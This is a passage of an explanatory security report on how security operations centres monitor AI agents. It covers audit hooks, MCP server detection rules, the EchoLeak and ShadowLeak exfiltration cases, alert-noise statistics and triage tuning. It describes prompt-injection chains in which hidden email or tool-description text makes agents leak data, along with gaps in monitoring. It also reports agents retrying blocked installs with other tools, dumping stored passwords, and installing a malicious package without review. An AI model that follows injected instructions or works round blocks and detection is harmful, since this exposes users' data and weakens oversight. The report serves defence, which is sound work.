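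Audit mode works differently here than in the cloud. Defender lets the action continue but still raises an alert, which Microsoft rates "Informational" so that it doesn't distract from urgent ones. Microsoft recommends auditing a few machines for one to two weeks before a wider release.

In June 2026 the feature supported two agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. By November Scalzi listed four, adding Codex CLI and the GitHub Copilot app. For agents without hooks, a second setting inspects their network requests. Scalzi warns that the feature still requires Defender's Beta channel and should be tested on a few devices. Miller (2026) says in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint* that it will also need Plan 2, one of the higher Defender licences. In November, Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a further extension of this protection on Windows, along with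 security assessments for agents built on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms. Those assessments cover how an agent is set up and don't add its tool calls to the log.

### Failed tool calls as early warnings

The NCSC's David C expects attackers to need practice. An outsider who emails a company's agent doesn't know which tools it has, what they are called or which files it may open. The first attempt might make the agent request a folder it can't access, and the second might name a tool that doesn't exist. If the SOC investigates these failed attempts, it has a chance to stop a third that might work.

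These failures may be spread over three employees and three days. A rule that counts failures per user or per conversation would then count only one for each, which is not unusual. The SOC should instead count failures by the source of the text the agent had just read, such as the sender's domain or the web page. Three failures after emails from one sender are worth investigating, even if they are weeks apart.

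Most failures will be harmless, because passwords expire, people delete files, and agents often guess an argument wrongly and try again. Microsoft's guide to Sentinel lists misconfiguration alongside reconnaissance and privilege abuse as possible causes of a sudden rise in failures. An expired password usually affects everyone who uses the tool, whereas an attacker's mistakes trace back to one source.

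Denied tool calls may be hard to detect in CloudAppEvents. Its June 2026 field list has an error message for failed tool calls but no error category, so a rule has to search for phrases such as "access denied", which vary from tool to tool.

Attackers can also buy a popular assistant, set it up in a private account and refine an email there until it works. The victim's log would then contain only the successful attempt. David C's advice is therefore most useful for agents that a company built itself, because outsiders have no copy to practise on.

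### Datadog's rules for MCP servers

A company can also collect logs from the systems that receive an agent's tool calls. Many agents reach their tools through MCP servers, and Mooney's *MCP security risks* describes detection rules in Datadog's SIEM that flag departures from normal use of these servers.

| What the rule looks for | A harmless cause | An injection it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Far more tool calls than usual | A new project | A single extra call |
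| A rise in failed calls | An expired password | A call the agent is allowed to make |
| A query unlike earlier ones | A new kind of search | A normal query for the wrong records |
| A rise in calls, then unusual queries | A new project with new searches | A few calls spread over a week |

The price list theft used three tool calls, so a rule that counts calls would probably miss it. The rule for unusual queries is more promising where queries follow a fixed pattern, as in a ticket system where people search by status and severity. In such a system, a semicolon or another character that can start a new command would stand out. Extra commands hidden in a query are a realistic danger, because Datadog's researchers found a database MCP server that would run several commands packed into one query. The same rule would be nearly useless for a tool that sends emails, because every email is different.

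Datadog's example search for failed calls looks for the web status codes 401 (failed login) and 500 (server error). A server that recognizes the caller but refuses permission normally returns 403, so a company should add that code. MCP also lets a server report a tool's error inside an otherwise successful response, and local MCP servers may not use web requests. In both cases, the search would need to check an error field instead of a status code.

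Mooney also suggests watching for changes to a tool's description. The model reads this text to determine what the tool does, so whoever runs the server can put instructions in it, even after the company has approved the tool. Mooney's example is a description that gains a block of text marked as important. Storing a hash of each approved description and comparing it daily with a hash of the current one would detect any change, however the new text is worded, but it would also flag every legitimate update.

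Under MCP, each server's provider decides what to log, so the records differ between servers. They also begin only when a request reaches the server, so a file server can log that an agent opened the price list, but not that it read an email a few seconds earlier. To use these logs in the three-step rule, the company has to pass the conversation ID with each call and make the server store it. Datadog recommends ignoring test servers in some rules to reduce noise, which is reasonable only if those servers hold no copies of real data.

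### Which records would have shown EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good historical test for this kind of monitoring. An attacker could steal company data by sending a single email, without the victim clicking on anything. The research group Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world attack of this kind on an AI system in production.

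*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that in the researchers' demonstration, Copilot retrieved data from beyond the email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers, so nobody can check a real victim's logs, but the steps of the attack are known and each could have left a record.

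| Step | Where to look | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail log | Any sign that Copilot will read it |
| The employee asks Copilot a question | Copilot's audit record | Any sign of an attack |
| Copilot retrieves the email and other data | References in the same audit record | The reason it retrieved them |
| The data leaves in a web request | Web proxy or DNS log, if the request crossed the company's network | The link to Copilot |

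The audit record is the most useful of these. Microsoft includes the user, the time, the place, and references to the files, sites and other resources that Copilot used for its answer. It also includes the prompt and any matches with sensitivity labels. If the references included the outside email and a confidential file, an analyst would have two of the three steps in one record, even if the email had arrived days before the question.

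The last step is harder to detect because the data didn't leave through a tool for sending, so the three-step rule would have had no SEND to match. A SOC would have had to join Copilot's record to the proxy log by user and time, then look for a connection to an unfamiliar site within a minute or so of the answer. Employees often open unfamiliar sites, so most matches would be harmless. A proxy that decrypts traffic would help because it could record an unusually long web address full of encoded text. The text of Copilot's answer could have helped too, but Microsoft doesn't mention that text in either of its descriptions.

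Today's agent monitoring would have added little, because Copilot is not among the agents Scalzi lists. A company with every Agent 365 feature switched on could still have needed Copilot's separate audit log.

Even the proxy log would not have helped with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent search the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the data from there, so the user's browser and their company's computers might have recorded nothing.

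## What AI tools do to the alert queue

Security software tends to raise alerts about much of the ordinary work that AI agents do on employees' laptops, whereas an agent on a provider's servers may leave a company with no record of a theft. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) measured these alerts for Intezer, a company that sells automated triage, which sorts alerts and closes those it classifies as harmless. Of about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations, roughly 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI tools, and only about 15 of those were real attacks.

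### Noise, unsafe use and attacks

Fishbein sorted the AI-related alerts into three categories. The numbers in the table are calculated from the published shares.

| Category | Share | Approximate number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | 68,700 | A genuine installer triggers a ransomware rule |
| Unsafe use | 5.8% | 4,200 | An agent copies every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file to read one of them |
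| Real attack | 0.02% | 15 | A phishing email uses an AI company's name |

Unsafe use exposes the company to attack, even though no attacker is involved. The most common form is an agent running with its permission prompts turned off, so it acts without asking the user.

AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, a nearly eightfold increase that averages about 67% a month. Fishbein also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months, without reconciling the two figures. Intezer took on new customers during the study, so part of the growth may come from monitoring more companies.

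Intezer's software had already processed these alerts without human help. It judged 79.8% of them harmless but closed 81.7%, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, after rating them suspicious or malicious. It escalated 5.4% to an analyst and flagged the rest for follow-up. Fishbein thinks unsafe use deserves the most attention, but the software escalated fewer alerts than there were cases of unsafe use, so at least about 300 of those cases did not go straight to an analyst.

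A company that sells automated triage benefits from the finding that most alerts don't need a person. Fishbein also doesn't explain how the researchers sorted 73,000 alerts or how often a second person checked the result.

### Why older rules match coding agents

Many detection rules are based on the assumption that harmless programs rarely do certain things, but coding agents do them all the time. In one of Fishbein's examples, OpenAI's agent Codex opened a Windows command shell, looked for a free network port, started a Python script and saved its output to a log file. A detection rule reported a possible reverse shell, a connection that lets an intruder control a machine from outside. The sequence of programs was similar to that of a reverse shell, but the ports were on the developer's own laptop and the script was part of the developer's project.

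Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* describes another case, in which Codex tried to install Python. It first tried to download the installer from Python's official website with a Windows tool for managing certificates, and Sophos' security software blocked the attempt. Codex tried again a second later and several more times ten minutes after that, then switched to a different Windows tool, which the software also blocked. Intruders like both tools because the tools are already on the machine, and intruders also switch tools when one fails. Such persistence used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple malicious script, but an agent also shows it whenever it has trouble finishing a task.

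Sophos collected seven days of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026 and looked at the rules that matched programs started by AI agents. It counted machines instead of alerts, so a machine that triggered the same rule 500 times counted once. Among rules that block an action, 56.2% of matches concerned access to passwords and other credentials, and 28.8% concerned running suspicious commands or programs. Among rules that only record an action, 38.5% of matches concerned attempts to avoid detection, and 34.0% concerned network traffic like that of an intruder controlling a machine.

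Sophos published percentages but no counts. The percentages for blocking rules are consistent with as few as 73 matches, 41 of them for credentials and 21 for commands, so the study may cover very few machines. Sophos calls it a "first-pass, short signal dump". Neither Sophos nor Fishbein gives a false positive rate.

Fishbein of Intezer calls nearly all of these alerts noise, while Sophos, which writes rules of this kind, argues that the rules work as designed. One of its examples is GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents that decrypts a browser's saved login data to automate a browsing session. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should match it.

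*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, an earlier study by Yang, Chen and colleagues, distinguishes false positives from benign triggers. A false positive is an alert that is wrong about what happened, such as a ransomware alert about the genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude. A benign trigger is an accurate alert about an event that has a legitimate explanation, as with the decrypted login data. A SOC can fix a false positive by correcting the rule, but a benign trigger requires a decision about whether agents should be allowed to take the action that triggered the alert.

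### Who ran the command?

A coding agent normally runs under its user's account, so Windows records the same user whether the employee typed a command or the agent issued it. SRA's *The AI Attribution Problem Nobody in Security Is Talking About* (2026) notes that Microsoft Defender has no field to mark an action as an AI's.

AI agents weaken one of the analyst's oldest checks, calling the account's owner to ask about an action. Fishbein points out that an action the owner knew nothing about used to suggest that an intruder had taken over the machine. Now an employee may truthfully deny running a command that an agent ran, and a dishonest employee can blame the agent. Proof that the agent ran the command does not establish who asked for it.

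SRA, a security consultancy, suggests scoring each action from 0 to 100 by how likely it is that an AI caused it. Actions by the Claude program itself score at least 90. If Claude reads a document and Word edits it shortly afterward, the edit scores between 50 and 79, because Claude may have been operating Word. SRA doesn't report how often the scores are right. An employee's own edit to a document that Claude is summarising could easily score in the same range.

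A more direct method is to have the agent report its actions through hooks. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the company did this for Cursor, an AI code editor, on its own employees' computers. When a command triggers an alert, an analyst can check these records to see whether Cursor ran it at that time. In the first two months, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines. Agents read files about four times as often as they ran commands.

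Elastic chose not to log prompts, answers or file contents, which made the project easier for its engineers to accept. The log can therefore show that an agent ran a command but not why. A developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks or edit the log before it leaves the laptop.

Online services also have difficulty distinguishing an agent's actions from its user's. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) reviews five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials and lists this missing attribution among their causes. Microsoft's separate agent identities address the problem for agents that a company registers, but not for agents that use a developer's password or key.

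### What 15 attacks in 73,000 alerts can show

The real attacks Fishbein found were mainly phishing emails that used AI brand names. One mentioned a supposed contract with Anthropic to make a large payment request look legitimate, and another invited the recipient to join a fake Google advertising service named after Gemini. These emails were ordinary phishing and did not attack an AI model. None of the attacks Intezer confirmed came from a company's own agent.

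The 73,000 alerts don't show that prompt injection is rare, because most came from tools that monitor programs, emails and sign-ins and don't read prompts. An injection that only changed an account number in a summary wouldn't raise an alert. One that made an agent run a strange command might, but an analyst who couldn't see the prompt could reasonably classify the alert as noise.

The 0.02% is therefore the precision of AI-related alerts, counting phishing as a true positive, and not the base rate of attacks on AI tools. No prompt injection attacks were found, but the recall for them is unknown. If it is close to zero, there could have been almost any number of attacks.

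Uber has better evidence because its detector reads the text. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that collects prompts, the agent's reasoning and tool calls from the files that coding agents keep on employees' Macs. Within ten months it was running on over 7,200 machines, and it processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as real, 17% as real but harmless and 49% as false. The harmless ones came mainly from Uber's own security testers.

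Most of the real alerts concerned passwords and keys that sessions had accidentally exposed outside the company, which Fishbein would probably have counted as unsafe use. Li and colleagues call most other kinds of attack "exceedingly rare", which is some evidence that successful injections were uncommon at Uber, but the detector can miss them. In AgentDojo, it caught all 38 attacks and raised three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. In Uber's own, broader test, it raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks but missed 14 of 42 attacks, including four of the five that abused permissions.

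The web pages that agents read do contain injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 instructions aimed at AI systems on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Many were not attempts at theft, and some only tried to protect a site's content or detect bots. In controlled tests, models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time. When an agent ignores the instructions, there is nothing for endpoint software to flag, so Intezer's count doesn't measure how often agents encounter them.

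### Eleven attacks among 115 million alerts

Alert queues with hardly any real attacks are not new. Yang and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts that a US supercomputing centre recorded between 2018 and 2022, and linked about 0.01% to true attacks. This share is similar to Intezer's 0.02%, but the details show that such a share is a poor guide to the number of attacks.

The 0.01% comes from the last 20 months of the study, when 1,114 of 14.4 million alerts belonged to only three true attacks. One of them, a break-in through a misconfigured database, caused 1,101 alerts because the intruder used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. Of the other two, one caused 12 alerts and the other caused one. Without the database attack, the share would have been more than 80 times smaller, even though two of the three attacks would have remained.

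The centre had 11 true attacks over all four years, and four of them triggered no network alert. Account owners, network administrators or other tools found those four. Yang and colleagues could count them because the centre kept investigation reports on successful attacks, regardless of how it discovered them. Fishbein started from alerts, so the results could not include attacks that triggered none.

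Yang and colleagues classified 49% of the recent alerts as benign triggers and 27% as failed attacks. They could not explain the other 24%, even with help from two of the centre's analysts. Fishbein has no category for unexplained alerts. Intezer may have had better information about each event, but some of the alerts it counted as noise could have come from activity that only looked legitimate.

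### What each kind of tuning could hide

Fishbein's first recommendation is to tune the older rules that raise the most false alarms. A SOC can do this in several ways, and each could hide something.

| Change | Advantage | What it could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress alerts about signed AI programs | Removes most of the noise | A genuine agent that runs malicious code or follows a hidden instruction |
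| Lower the severity of these alerts | Keeps a record of every match | An attack that does its damage before anyone reads the alert |
| Run agents in an isolated environment | Limits what they can reach and separates their actions from the user's | Activity inside that environment, unless it has its own monitoring |

A program's digital signature shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but not whose instructions an agent is following or whether the code it downloads is safe. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the tool for calling many model providers. The security company SentinelOne reports that a Claude Code session with its permission prompts turned off installed one of them without human review. SentinelOne's software stopped the malicious process. A rule that ignored everything started by a genuine copy of Claude Code would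 have hidden that process.

Malicious code can also start a genuine agent. According to JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025), attackers compromised a popular programming tool and tried to use the AI agents already installed on victims' machines. A safer exception would cover only one rule and the actions of one signed installer, so alerts about programs the agent starts later would still appear.

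Elastic investigated a case from July 2026 that shows why closing such alerts automatically is risky. On a developer's Mac, commands run under Claude Code made a local program reachable from the internet, logged in to it through a temporary public address, and installed background tasks to keep the connection open after a restart. Elastic could not tell from the evidence whether the developer wanted to check a dashboard from elsewhere or an intruder was at work. It advises against closing an alert just because a trusted agent started the program.

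One of Elastic's published rules raises any alert from Elastic's endpoint software to critical if an AI tool started the program involved, since the cause might be prompt injection or a malicious package. Elastic (2026) gives these alerts a risk score of 99. If 94% of them were noise, as in Intezer's data, the most urgent part of the queue would be mostly harmless alerts. Similarly, a single rule at one customer caused 55% of Intezer's critical alerts, and a coding agent had triggered it by setting up its working environment.

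It is better to base severity on what the agent did. In the July case, Elastic recommends treating ordinary programs started by an agent as background information, and keeping severity high when the agent exposes credentials, opens a tunnel to the internet or installs something that survives a restart. This approach does not address attacks that stay within ordinary activity.

Many SOCs also merge repeated alerts, which can remove evidence. At the supercomputing centre, a scan of 200 machines became one alert that didn't list the machines. Yang and colleagues had to recover the list from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

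Alerts about agents with permission prompts turned off need separate treatment, because they are the largest source of false alarms, yet turning the prompts off is also the main form of unsafe use. Suppressing the alerts would erase the record of which machines are exposed. A SOC could instead list those machines in a weekly report and let the company decide whether to allow the setting. Anthropic publishes instructions for administrators who want to block it in Claude Code.

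Fishbein suggests separating agents from users by running the agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted access. A command inside it almost certainly came from the agent, and the agent can't reach the passwords in the employee's browser. But security software on the laptop may not be able to monitor what happens inside. Canale and Soulis' detector, for example, missed an agent in a Linux virtual machine. Isolation is also weaker if the agent can still control programs outside. SRA notes that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs in a virtual machine but can work with applications on the laptop. Any agent also needs some files and keys for its task, and a hidden instruction could cause the agent to misuse them.

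### Checking what automated triage closes

The faster the number of AI-related alerts grows, the more a SOC will depend on software to close them. Uber's detector shows the risk of closing them too early. A cheap model screens each session first and sends only suspicious ones to a slower model that can look up the source code of tools and the company's policies. In Uber's test, the first model settled 41% of the tasks by itself. When Li and colleagues removed it and sent everything to the second, recall rose from 67% to 81%, so the first model had evidently been closing some real attacks. Removing it also added two false alarms and raised costs by 29%.

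*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that text in logs can also sway an AI triage model, so a SOC should treat the model's verdict as advice.

Random checks of closed alerts are better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. If an analyst reviews 300 closed alerts and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. But Intezer's software closed about 59,600 AI-related alerts, so a 1% error rate would still mean nearly 600 mistakes. If 15 of the 59,600 were real attacks, an analyst would have to review about 10,800 alerts at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

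Analysts would use that time better if they chose alerts by their possible consequences. They could review every closed alert in which an agent read stored passwords, opened a tunnel or changed a security setting, and sample the rest. The SOC should also keep closed alerts searchable so that, if a package or document later turns out to be malicious, analysts can look for agents that used it and reopen their alerts.
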